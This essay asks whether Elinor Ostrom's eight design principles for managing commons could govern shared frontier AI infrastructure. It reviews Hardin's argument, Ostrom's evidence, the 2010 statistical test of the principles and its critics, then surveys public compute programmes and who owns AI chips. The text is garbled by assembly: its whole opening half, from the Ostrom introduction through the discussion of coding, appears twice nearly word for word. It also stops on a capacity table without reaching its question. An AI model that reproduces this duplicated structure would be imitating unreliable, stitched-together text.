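# Do Ostrom's design principles fit the governance of shared frontier AI infrastructure?

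## What did Ostrom find, and how strong is the evidence?

Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) was an American political scientist who studied how people who share a pasture, forest, fishery or irrigation canal keep it from ruin. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) listed eight "design principles", features that recur in communities that have done this for generations. The list became the best-known result of its field, and she received the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2009. She was responding to an older, more pessimistic argument by the ecologist Garrett Hardin.

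### Hardin's pasture

Hardin (1968), in *Tragedy of the Commons*, described a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale, a gain Hardin put at nearly +1. Everyone who uses the pasture shares the harm from the overgrazing it causes, so the herdsman bears only a fraction of −1. He therefore gains by adding the animal, and then by adding another, and every other herdsman reasons the same way.

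Some invented numbers make the trap easier to see. Say that ten herdsmen share a pasture, and that each animal is worth 220 dollars less one dollar for every animal grazing there, since crowded animals are thin animals. With 11 animals each, 110 in all, an animal is worth 110 dollars and each man's herd is worth 1,210. No other number of animals would make the ten of them richer as a group. Now one herdsman adds a twelfth. Every animal on the pasture drops to 109 dollars. His herd is worth 12 × 109 = 1,308 dollars, a gain of 98, while the other nine lose 11 dollars each, 99 in all. The group is a dollar poorer and he is 98 dollars richer, and the other nine have the same reason to follow him. In this example they stop at 20 animals apiece, when an animal is worth 20 dollars and each herd 400, about a third of what it was worth at the start. (Hardin's own version is harsher: his herdsmen add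 animals without limit.)

Hardin applied the same reasoning to pollution, where people put something into a commons instead of taking something out. A factory owner who dumps waste into a river saves the whole cost of treating it and suffers a small share of the damage. Hardin thought private property, or something like it, could save a pasture, but air and flowing water can't easily be fenced, so he wanted coercive laws or taxes to protect them.

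### Open access and the commons

In a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (edited by Ingram and Hong, 2009), Ostrom granted that tropical deforestation and the collapse of many ocean fisheries had seemed to support Hardin's argument. But she objected that his pasture is a case of open access, meaning a resource that anyone may use under no rules. The commons that historians and anthropologists had studied in the field had members and rules. Hardin had assumed that users could not write rules for themselves and that someone outside had to impose them.

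In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), Hardin concluded from his critics that his biggest mistake had been omitting the word "unmanaged". He accepted that a managed commons may work or fail, but still held that an unmanaged one ends in ruin once demand outgrows it. *Digging deeper into Hardin's pasture* (2014) pointed out that the tragedy also depends on privately owned cattle and a market with enforceable contracts, without which a herdsman would have no reason to add an extra animal, even on an open pasture.

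The resources in question are common-pool resources, which are subtractable but hard to make excludable. A resource is subtractable if one person's use leaves less for others, as when one farmer's irrigation leaves less water for the next. It is excludable if its holders can, at reasonable cost, keep people from using it. Carpenter (1998), in *Sustainability and Common-pool Resources*, attributed the difficulty of exclusion to the size of the resource, whether natural or built. Grain in a locked barn is subtractable and easily guarded, so it is a private good. A lighthouse beam is neither subtractable nor excludable, so it is a public good.

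Rules are themselves a public good. If some of the herdsmen spend their evenings negotiating a limit on animals, all ten benefit, including those who stayed at home. Enforcing the limit is another public good, with the same temptation to leave the work to somebody else. So the users face a second dilemma in making rules and a third in enforcing them, and a theory that expects them to fail at the first should expect them to fail at the other two. Yet some groups do make and enforce rules. In laboratory experiments, groups overharvested, much as the theory predicts, when their members decided anonymously and could not talk. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom 2009), the article version of her Nobel lecture, reports that letting people communicate reduced the overharvesting and raised everyone's joint earnings.

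Users also do not need to own the resource outright. Ostrom and Edella Schlager split property into five rights: to enter, harvest, manage, exclude others and sell. In Schlager's study of inshore fisheries, fishers who held the first three could already organise themselves, and the right to exclude others helped them further. The right to sell, which many economists had treated as the essence of property, mattered much less.

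### The eight principles

Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University coded many case studies into a database, and she looked for specific rules that the long-lived systems shared. She recalled in her Ingram and Hong chapter that after weeks of searching she felt like "a dope", because she had found none. Japanese villages gave rights to households, Swiss villages gave them to individual citizens, and Spanish irrigators held theirs through their land. So she looked instead for broader features that quite different rules had in common, then checked whether the failed systems lacked them. The list below describes these features in plain words, with examples from her 1990 book.

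1. Clear boundaries. Boundary rules fix who may use the resource and what the resource includes. In Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, residents formed an association in 1483 to regulate their mountain pasture. An outsider who bought land in the village gained no right to that pasture, and the existing members decided whom to admit.
2. Rules that fit the place, and burdens that match benefits. Limits on use suit local conditions, and those who take more also contribute more to provision, the work and money that build and maintain the resource. In a Philippine federation of nine irrigation associations, the three that supplied 48 percent of the labour and materials received 55 percent of the water. The three that supplied 30 percent received 25, and the three that supplied 22 percent received 20.
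3. Collective choice. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them. In 1435, 84 irrigators from two canals near Valencia met in a monastery to settle who had rights to water, how to share it in bad years and what fines to levy.
4. Monitoring. The people who check on the resource and its users are users themselves, or are accountable to them. Valencian farmers take water in a fixed order, so the next in line waits by the canal and can see what the farmer ahead is doing. Both of them can watch the paid guards.
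5. Graduated sanctions. Penalties start small and rise with the gravity or repetition of a violation. In Japanese mountain villages a mounted patrolman might settle an occasional offence by demanding some sake. Offenders also lost their harvest and had to pay the village to get their tools and horses back, and the worst cases ended in ostracism or even banishment.
6. Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes. Valencia's water court has for centuries met on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral, without lawyers, and it decides on the spot.
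7. Minimal recognition of the right to organise. Outside authorities leave the users' rules standing. Fishers on many coasts decide among themselves who may fish and with what gear. If officials presume that only the government can make such rules, anyone who dislikes one can go over the fishers' heads.
8. Nested enterprises, for resources that are parts of larger systems. Governing bodies work in layers, each with its own tasks. Farmers on each of seven Valencian canals elect a chief officer, and the seven officers meet to decide when low-water rules begin on all the canals.

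Ostrom explains why users follow the rules with an idea from Margaret Levi's work on taxpayers, "quasi-voluntary compliance", in which people choose to pay as long as they believe that others are paying and that those who don't may be caught. A user in effect promises to follow the rules, except in emergencies, if the others do. Monitoring keeps that promise reasonable, and it also benefits whoever does it. A farmer by the canal learns whether the neighbours are cheating, and so whether to go on complying, and guards in several of the systems kept part of the fines. Users who write their own rules can also choose ones that are easy to check.

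This also explains the small fines, which had puzzled her. She had spent 15 years studying the police, and had learned from the economics of crime that a penalty must outweigh the expected gain. Records of fines survive from Castellón, a Spanish irrigation system much like Valencia's. Guards and farmers there brought 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, most of them worth pennies, and two thirds of the people fined in a year appear only once. Ostrom estimated that the irrigators had about 25,000 chances a year to steal water, against some 200 recorded thefts, or 0.8 percent. Even if the guards missed three thefts in four, the rate would be only about 3 percent. She thought a small fine worked mostly by letting the offender know that somebody had noticed, and would notice if the neighbours stole too.

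Not every community relied on leniency. In the Japanese village of Shiwa, during a severe drought, one broken dike could have done so much harm that all the adult men patrolled every night, watching the dikes and each other.

This evidence supports only cautious conclusions. Ostrom picked these communities because they had lasted. They also shared conditions that are not on her list of principles. Their populations were stable, people expected their grandchildren to farm the same land, and the users did not differ greatly in wealth, skills or ethnicity. She called the list "still quite speculative" and would not yet claim that any principle was necessary for success.

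### Counting the cases

Twenty years later, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) tested the list more broadly in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They gathered 91 studies published since 1990 that were relevant to the principles, whether or not the studies named them. From these they identified 77 cases, each a particular place where one or more communities managed a shared resource. They counted a case as a success if its author reported successful long-term environmental management and as a failure if the author reported a clear breakdown, and left the entry blank if the account was ambiguous. They likewise recorded whether each principle was present, absent or impossible to judge. Principles 1, 2 and 4 each contain two conditions, which they assessed separately, so they had eleven items instead of eight.

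For each row they ran Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. On user boundaries, 63 cases had usable entries, and 31 of the 33 successes had clear boundaries, compared with 8 of the 30 failures. Holding fixed the total numbers of successes and of cases with clear boundaries, the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided (the P-value) is below one in ten thousand. The table also gives the ratio of supporting to contrary cases. A case supports a principle if it succeeded with it or failed without it, and is contrary otherwise.

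| Principle | Successes that had it | Failures that had it | Supporting cases per contrary case | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A. User boundaries | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 5.3 | below 0.0001 |
| 1B. Resource boundaries | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 | 2.2 | 0.049 |
| 2A. Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 2B. Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 | 0.002 |
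| 3. Collective choice | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 2.8 | 0.001 |
| 4A. Monitors present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 3.8 | below 0.0001 |
| 4B. Monitors accountable to users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 11.7 | below 0.0001 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 2.3 | 0.019 |
| 6. Conflict resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 | 3.2 | 0.01 |
| 7. Right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.2 | 0.032 |
| 8. Nested enterprises | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.0 | 0.065 |

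Every row points the way Ostrom expected, and every row except nested enterprises passes the usual 5 percent threshold. Nested enterprises pass only at 10 percent. (The P-values for principle 2 are slightly off: the counts give about 0.002 for 2A and 0.0003 for 2B, which changes nothing of substance.)

The ratios need some care, though. Of the 51 cases with usable entries on nested enterprises, 31 were successes, so always guessing "success" would be right 31 times. Guessing by whether the system was nested would be right 34 times, which is only a small improvement. Graduated sanctions have nearly as low a ratio but are more informative, giving 25 correct guesses out of 36, against 19 for the best blind guess. The ratio of 11.7 for accountable monitors rests on only nine failures. The gap between having monitors and having monitors who are accountable to the users seems solid. Ten of 28 failed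 systems had monitors of some kind, while one of nine had accountable ones.

Cox and colleagues ran eleven tests, so a few low P-values could be due to chance. Dividing the 5 percent threshold by eleven is a crude correction, and probably too strict, but it is a useful check. Six results meet the corrected threshold: user boundaries, both halves of principle 2, collective choice and both halves of monitoring. The results for resource boundaries, graduated sanctions, conflict resolution, the right to organise and nested enterprises do not.

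### What the counts cannot settle

None of this shows that the principles cause success. A prosperous, trusting village may find it easy to hold meetings and pay guards, in which case the institutions are partly a result of success. They can also be a response to failure. Arun Agrawal, a political scientist, and Ashwini Chhatre compared 95 community forests in India and found that those with a guard were in worse condition, which they attributed to villagers hiring guards when a forest is already in trouble. An earlier study of Himalayan forests, by Agrawal and Gautam Yadama, had found instead that the more months a guard worked, the better the forest's condition.

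Many of the 77 cases lacked usable entries for some principles. Only 36 had them for graduated sanctions, and only 22 for the match between benefits and contributions. Authors presumably mention a feature more often when they think it mattered, which would make the principles look better supported than they are. The entries also rely on the authors' own accounts. When the coders' impression of a case differed from its author's, they used the author's view, and not every case was independently checked by two coders. Many authors had gone through Ostrom's list item by item, so they had the theory in mind when they judged whether it fitted.

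An earlier draft gives a sense of how much the coding matters. *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas, 2009) counted 112 studies under a looser scheme. It had 44 cases supporting conflict resolution and 2 contrary ones, a ratio of 22; in the version a year later, the ratio was 3.2. The ratio for graduated sanctions fell from 5.0 to 2.3. Accountable monitors ranked near the top in both versions and nested enterprises at the bottom, so I would put more weight on the two ends of the ranking than on its middle.

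## What did Ostrom find, and how strong is the evidence?

Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) was an American political scientist who studied how people who share a pasture, forest, fishery or irrigation canal keep it from ruin. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) listed eight features, which she called design principles, that recur in communities that have done this for generations. She received the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2009. She was responding to an earlier, more pessimistic argument by the ecologist Garrett Hardin.

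### Hardin's pasture

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal receives all the proceeds from its sale, a gain Hardin put at nearly +1. Everyone who uses the pasture shares the effects of the overgrazing it causes, so the herdsman's own loss is only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore gains by adding another animal, and then another.

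Some invented numbers make the trap easier to see. Say that ten herdsmen share a pasture, and that each animal is worth 220 dollars less one dollar for every animal grazing there, since crowded animals are thin animals. With 11 animals each, 110 in all, an animal is worth 110 dollars and each man's herd is worth 1,210. No other number of animals would make the ten of them richer as a group. Now one herdsman adds a twelfth. Every animal on the pasture drops to 109 dollars. His herd is worth 12 × 109 = 1,308 dollars, a gain of 98, while the other nine lose 11 dollars each, 99 in all. The group is a dollar poorer, he is 98 dollars richer, and the other nine have the same reason to follow him. In this example they stop at 20 animals apiece, when an animal is worth 20 dollars and each herd 400, about a third of what it was worth at the start. (Hardin's own version is harsher: his herdsmen add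 animals without limit.)

Hardin applied the same reasoning to pollution, where people add something harmful to a shared resource instead of taking something from it. A factory owner who dumps waste into a river saves the whole cost of treating it and suffers only a small share of the damage. Hardin thought private property, or something like it, could save a pasture, but nobody can easily fence air or flowing water, so he wanted coercive laws or taxes to control pollution.

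### Open access and the commons

In a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies*, edited by Ingram and Hong (2009), Ostrom granted that tropical deforestation and the collapse of many ocean fisheries had seemed to support Hardin's warning. But she objected that his pasture is open access, meaning that anyone may use it without rules. The commons that historians and anthropologists had found in the field had members and rules. Hardin had assumed that users could not write their own rules and that an outsider had to impose them.

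Hardin later wrote in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (1998) that, judging from his critics, his most serious mistake had been to leave out the word "unmanaged". He accepted that a managed commons may work or fail, but still held that overuse ruins an unmanaged one. *Digging deeper into Hardin's pasture* (2014) traced the tragedy partly to privately owned cattle and a market with enforceable contracts, without which a herdsman would have no reason to add the extra animal, even on an open pasture.

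Ostrom studied common-pool resources, which are subtractable but hard to make excludable. A resource is subtractable if one person's use leaves less for others, as when water one farmer puts on a field is no longer available to the next. It is excludable if its holders can, at reasonable cost, keep people from using it. Carpenter (1998), in *Sustainability and Common-pool Resources*, attributed the difficulty of exclusion to size, since a common-pool resource, natural or built, is large enough to make keeping people out costly. Grain in a locked barn is subtractable and excludable, so it is a private good. A lighthouse beam is neither, so it is a public good.

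Rules are a public good. If some of the herdsmen negotiate a limit on animals, all ten benefit, including those who didn't help. Enforcing the limit is another public good, and each herdsman is again tempted to leave the work to others. Users therefore face a second dilemma in making rules and a third in enforcing them. Anyone who expects them to fail at the first should expect them to fail at all three, yet some groups succeed. Laboratory groups overharvested, much as the theory predicts, when their members decided anonymously and could not talk. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, the article version of her Nobel lecture, reported that letting people communicate reduced overharvesting and raised their joint earnings.

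The users also do not need to own the resource outright. Ostrom and her colleague Edella Schlager split property into five rights: to enter, to harvest, to manage, to exclude others and to sell. In Schlager's study of inshore fisheries, fishers who held the first three could organise themselves, and the right to exclude others helped them further. The right to sell, which many economists had treated as the essence of property, mattered much less.

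### The eight principles

Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University coded many case studies into a database, and she looked for specific rules that the long-lived systems shared. She recalled in her Ingram and Hong chapter that after weeks of looking she felt like "a dope" because she could find none. Japanese villages gave rights to households, Swiss villages gave them to individual citizens, and Spanish irrigators' rights came with their land. So she looked instead for broader features that quite different rules had in common, and then checked whether the failed systems lacked them. These features are listed below, with examples from Ostrom's 1990 book.

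1. Clear boundaries. Boundary rules fix who may use the resource and what the resource includes. In Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, residents formed an association in 1483 to regulate their mountain pasture. An outsider who bought land in the village gained no right to that pasture, and the existing members decided whom to admit.
2. Rules that fit the place, and burdens that match benefits. Limits on use suit local conditions, and those who take more also contribute more to provision, the work and money that build and maintain the resource. In a Philippine federation of nine irrigation associations, the three that supplied 48 percent of the labour and materials received 55 percent of the water. The three that supplied 30 percent received 25, and the three that supplied 22 percent received 20.
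3. Collective choice. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them. In 1435, 84 irrigators from two canals in Valencia met in a monastery to settle who had rights to water, how to share it in bad years and what fines to levy.
4. Monitoring. The people who check on the resource and its users are users themselves, or are accountable to them. Valencian farmers take water in a fixed order, so the next in line waits by the canal and can see what the farmer ahead is doing. Both of them can watch the guards whom they pay.
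5. Graduated sanctions. Penalties start small and rise with the gravity or repetition of a violation. In Japanese mountain villages a mounted patrolman might settle an occasional offence by demanding some sake. Offenders also lost their harvest and had to pay the village to get their tools and horses back, and the worst cases ended in ostracism or even banishment.
6. Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes. Valencia's water court has for centuries met on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral, without lawyers, and its members decide on the spot.
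7. Minimal recognition of the right to organise. Outside authorities leave the users' rules standing. Fishers on many coasts decide among themselves who may fish and with what gear. If officials presume that only the government can make such rules, anyone who dislikes one can go over the fishers' heads.
8. Nested enterprises, for resources that are parts of larger systems. Governing bodies work in layers, each with its own tasks. Farmers on each of seven Valencian canals elect a chief officer, and the seven officers meet to decide when low-water procedures begin.

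Ostrom explained why users follow the rules with an idea from Margaret Levi's work on taxpayers, "quasi-voluntary compliance". Taxpayers choose to pay as long as they believe that others are paying too and that the authorities may catch those who don't. Similarly, users in effect promise to follow the rules, except in dire emergencies, if the others do. Monitoring keeps that promise reasonable, and it also benefits the monitor. A farmer watching the canal learns whether the neighbours are cheating, and so whether to keep complying, and guards in several of the systems kept part of the fines. Users who write their own rules can also choose ones that are easy to check.

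The small fines had puzzled Ostrom, who had spent 15 years studying the police, because in the economics of crime a penalty is supposed to outweigh the expected gain. Surviving fine books from Castellón, a Spanish irrigation system much like Valencia's, record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. The fines were worth a few pennies at most, and two thirds of the offenders in a given year appear only once. Ostrom estimated that the irrigators had about 25,000 chances a year to steal water, against some 200 recorded thefts, or 0.8 percent. Even if the guards missed three thefts in four, the rate would be only about 3 percent. She thought small fines worked mostly by showing offenders that somebody had noticed, and would notice their neighbours too.

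Not every community relied on leniency. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, all the adult men patrolled the dikes every night and watched each other, because one farmer breaking a dike for water could have done great harm.

Ostrom called her list of principles "still quite speculative" and would not yet claim that any of them was necessary for success. She picked these communities because they had lasted, and they also shared circumstances that are not on her list. Their populations were stable, people expected their grandchildren to inherit the land, and the users did not differ greatly in wealth, skills or ethnicity.

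### Counting the cases

Twenty years later, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) tested the list more broadly in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They gathered 91 studies published after 1990 that bore on the principles, whether or not the studies mentioned them by name, and drew from them 77 cases, each a particular place where one or more communities managed a shared resource. They counted a case as a success if its author reported successful long-term environmental management, counted it as a failure if the author reported a clear breakdown, and left the outcome blank if the account was ambiguous. They also recorded whether each principle was present, absent or impossible to judge. Because principles 1, 2 and 4 each contain two conditions, they split them, which gave eleven items to assess instead of eight.

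For each row they ran Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. For user boundaries, 63 cases had usable entries, and boundaries were clear in 31 of the 33 successes but only 8 of the 30 failures. The test holds fixed the total numbers of successes and of cases with clear boundaries. If chance alone were at work, the probability of a split at least this lopsided (the P-value) would be below one in ten thousand. The table also gives the ratio of supporting to contrary cases. A case supports a principle if it succeeded with it or failed without it, and is contrary otherwise.

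| Principle | Successes that had it | Failures that had it | Supporting cases per contrary case | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A. User boundaries | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 5.3 | below 0.0001 |
| 1B. Resource boundaries | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 | 2.2 | 0.049 |
| 2A. Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 2B. Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 | 0.002 |
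| 3. Collective choice | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 2.8 | 0.001 |
| 4A. Monitors present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 3.8 | below 0.0001 |
| 4B. Monitors accountable to users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 11.7 | below 0.0001 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 2.3 | 0.019 |
| 6. Conflict resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 | 3.2 | 0.01 |
| 7. Right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.2 | 0.032 |
| 8. Nested enterprises | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.0 | 0.065 |

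Every row points the way Ostrom expected, and every row except nested enterprises passes the usual 5 percent threshold. Nested enterprises pass only at 10 percent. (The P-values for principle 2 are slightly off: the counts give about 0.002 for 2A and 0.0003 for 2B, which changes nothing of substance.)

The ratios need some care, though. Of the 51 cases with usable entries on nested enterprises, 31 were successes, so always guessing "success" would be right 31 times. Predicting from whether the system was nested would be right 34 times, which is not much better. Graduated sanctions have nearly as low a ratio but are a better predictor, with 25 of 36 cases right against 19 for the best blind guess. The high ratio of 11.7 for accountable monitors rests on only nine failures. Still, having monitors and having monitors who are accountable to the users look like quite different things. Ten of 28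 failed systems had monitors of some kind, while one of nine had accountable ones.

Cox and colleagues ran eleven tests, so a few low P-values could be due to chance. Dividing the 5 percent threshold by eleven is a useful check, though a rough and probably too strict one. Six results remain significant after this correction: user boundaries, both halves of principle 2, collective choice and both halves of monitoring. The results for resource boundaries, graduated sanctions, conflict resolution, the right to organise and nested enterprises do not.

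### What the counts cannot settle

None of this shows that the principles cause success. A prosperous, trusting village may find it easy to hold meetings and pay guards, in which case its institutions are partly a result of things going well. Villages may also create institutions in response to trouble. Arun Agrawal, a political scientist, and Ashwini Chhatre compared 95 community forests in India and found that those with a guard tended to be in worse condition. Their explanation was that villagers hire guards when the forest is already in poor condition. An earlier study of Himalayan forests, by Agrawal and Gautam Yadama, had found that forests were in better condition the more months a guard worked.

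Only 36 of the 77 cases had usable entries for graduated sanctions, and only 22 for the match between benefits and contributions. Case-study authors presumably mention a feature more often when they think it mattered, which would make the principles look better supported than they are. The entries also rely on the authors' own accounts. When the coders' impression of a case differed from its author's, the coders used the author's view, and a second coder did not check every case. Many of the authors had gone through Ostrom's list item by item, so they already had the theory in mind when they judged whether it fitted.

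An earlier draft suggests how much the results depend on coding. In *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas (2009) counted 112 studies and accepted whatever measure of success each author had used. Conflict resolution had 44 supporting cases and 2 contrary ones, a ratio of 22, which fell to 3.2 in the version a year later. The ratio for graduated sanctions fell from 5.0 to 2.3. The match between benefits and contributions ranked second in both versions and nested enterprises ranked last in both, so the ends of the ranking are probably more reliable than the middle.

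It may be wrong to assess the principles one at a time. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases, with three coders per case, and asked which combinations go with success. They used a stricter definition of success, which required no ecological deterioration and no trouble over conflict or trust. On average, the successes had 8.7 of the eleven features and the failures had 4.3. Of the systems with fewer than six features, 30 percent of the irrigation systems, 20 percent of the forests and none of the fisheries succeeded. Of those with more than nine, at least 83 percent succeeded in each sector.

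Baggio and colleagues looked for these combinations with qualitative comparative analysis, which uses Boolean logic to find conditions that are necessary or sufficient for an outcome. The method needs complete data, which only 27 of the 69 cases had. They therefore ran it three times: on the 27 complete cases, on all 69 with blanks counted as "absent", and on all 69 with blanks counted as "present". They gave more weight to results that held across the runs. Rules that fit local conditions and benefits in proportion to what people put in mattered everywhere. Clear user boundaries mattered more for resources that move, such as tuna, and monitoring mattered more for those that don't, such as forests. That is plausible, but eleven features allow 2,048 combinations, and 27 complete cases can cover at most 27 of them. They also found that their coding disagreed in places with the 2010 coding,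 and asked for better guidelines.

Agrawal had made a related objection in 2002, that Ostrom stated her principles as general features of successful commons even though the usefulness of one feature may depend on whether others are present. Oran Young, who studies international environmental institutions, concluded that one should first diagnose the type of problem and then match an institution to it. Cox and colleagues replied that his approach is compatible with Ostrom's principles if the principles are read as raising the odds of success, not guaranteeing it. The finding on tuna and forests gives some support to Agrawal's objection.

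Other critics objected that the list omits factors such as group size, leadership, dependence on the resource and links to outside markets. Ostrom answered, in the Ingram and Hong chapter, that these factors help to explain whether users organise, while her principles explain whether their arrangements last. This reply seems fair on group size but weaker on markets, which also seem to affect whether arrangements last. Several of the studies in the 2010 review describe arrangements that worked while a community was isolated but broke down once roads and buyers arrived.

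A deeper worry is that the principles may be symptoms of whatever made these groups succeed, rather than the cause of their success. Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued that Ostrom's successful cases were all communities of people who were vulnerable to one another, and that this is why they could build such institutions. Frances Cleaver, who studied village water supplies in western Zimbabwe, found that people there preferred spending time negotiating consensus to imposing sanctions. She also warned that participation can exist on paper while local elites or officials make the decisions. If these critics are right, a group of strangers could adopt all eight principles and still lack what made them work. The case counts cannot rule this out, or settle whether the principles hold for much larger resources, because nearly all the cases come from the kind of community the critics describe.

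Eduardo Araral criticized the 2010 review in a 2014 article, *Ostrom, Hardin and the commons*. Cox, Villamayor-Tomas and Arnold replied in *Design principles in commons science* (2016) that his critique contained factual errors. They also defended pooling case studies, arguing that large datasets covering many systems are otherwise hard to obtain. That is true, and it explains why researchers still use the method, but it does not make the accounts in the case studies more reliable.

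### The question for AI

Frontier models are among the most capable AI models of their time. Developers train and run them on compute, the processing capacity of large numbers of specialised chips. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model. Frontier models are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. For example, a model that can find software flaws for repair can also find them for an attack. Governments now pay for compute and models that many people share, and some proposals would have several states run frontier systems together. Could institutions with Ostrom's eight features hold the users and operators of such systems to common safety rules on testing, permitted use and security, when one violation may harm people across the world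 who never used the resource?

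## What would be shared, and can it be used up?

Governments mostly share computing power, and less often models. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a count of national AI projects by the Washington think tank CNAS, found that 59 percent provide infrastructure such as data centres and chips, 32 percent develop or adapt models and 9 percent build datasets. Infrastructure projects have also grown fastest in number, with more new ones in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

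Public compute is AI computing capacity that governments pay for and allocate to chosen users. The government need not own the machines. Davies and Vipra (2025), writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, count both hardware and vouchers for private cloud services as public compute.

### The programmes

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 under the National Science Foundation (NSF). It gives researchers and teachers computing time, data, models and training that others contribute. *NAIRR at 2 years*, published by NSF, lists 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had reached about 900 teams by September 2026. NSF is now making it permanent and has awarded 35 million dollars over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run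 an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will coordinate the contributors, build a single portal and train users. The award pays for this organisation, while the computers still belong to the agencies, universities and companies that offer time on them. A separate NSF programme will spend 100 million dollars on regional hubs, starting with ten, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026).

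The European counterpart is EuroHPC, a joint undertaking through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers together. Since 2024 it has also set up "AI factories", which adapt that capacity for training AI and offer it to European users. It had chosen 19 by October 2025. Its strongest machine, JUPITER in Germany, ranked fifth in the world in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A second machine of the same class should arrive in 2027.

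The "gigafactories" would be much larger, and nobody has built one yet. On 30 July 2026 the EU opened a call for up to seven. The 30 billion euros in the headlines is mostly money that officials hope to attract. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* gives the split as a little over 10 billion from the EU and its member states and 20 billion from private investors. In *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, Stan (2026) put the sum committed at about 1 billion and noted that the chips would still be American. The European Commission wants the sites running by mid-2028, according to Euronews's *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

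Britain's AI Research Resource links supercomputers that universities run. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and the government promised that year to expand the whole resource twentyfold by 2030. India's scheme is closer to vouchers. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, pays part of the price when start-ups and researchers rent chips from private companies, and by late 2025 it offered about 38,000 chips. Its budget of roughly 1.2 billion dollars over five years covers computing, data, models and training.

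Public models, built or run with public money for public use, are rarer. The best-known recent one is Apertus, which ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. They trained versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on a public supercomputer and published the weights and training code. Apertus was much less capable than the frontier models of its time.

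Some people also call for a "CERN for AI", after the laboratory near Geneva where European states have pooled money since 1954 for particle accelerators that none of them would build alone. People use the phrase for different things. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, likened the gigafactories to a CERN for AI when she announced them in February 2025, although they are to be separate sites with a lot of private money. Others mean a single international laboratory that would build and run frontier models for its member states. Only that laboratory, which is still a proposal, would have states share a frontier model as well as the machines.

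### Public and private capacity

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter and all Chinese companies together about 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of operations per second. The unit is rough because real performance depends on the job.

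The remaining quarter can't be assumed to be public, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a good part of it in a mixed category called "Other", which presumably includes government machines as well as those of many private firms. Epoch's separate dataset of AI supercomputers does distinguish the sectors. Using it, Epoch found that the private share of capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, because private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year and public capacity only 1.8-fold. At those rates, the ratio of private to public capacity grows by half every year.

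| Capacity | H100-equivalents (approximate) | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,400 | 2025 |
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | 2025 |
| One EU gigafactory | 250,000 | planned for mid-2028 |
| Seven EU gigafactories | 1.8 million | planned for mid-2028 |
| Meta's Prometheus data centre | 760,000 | May 2026 |
| Everything OpenAI used | 1.7 million | December 2025 |
| Everything Google owned | 5 million | end of 2025 |
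| All AI chips sold worldwide | 20 million | end of 2025 |

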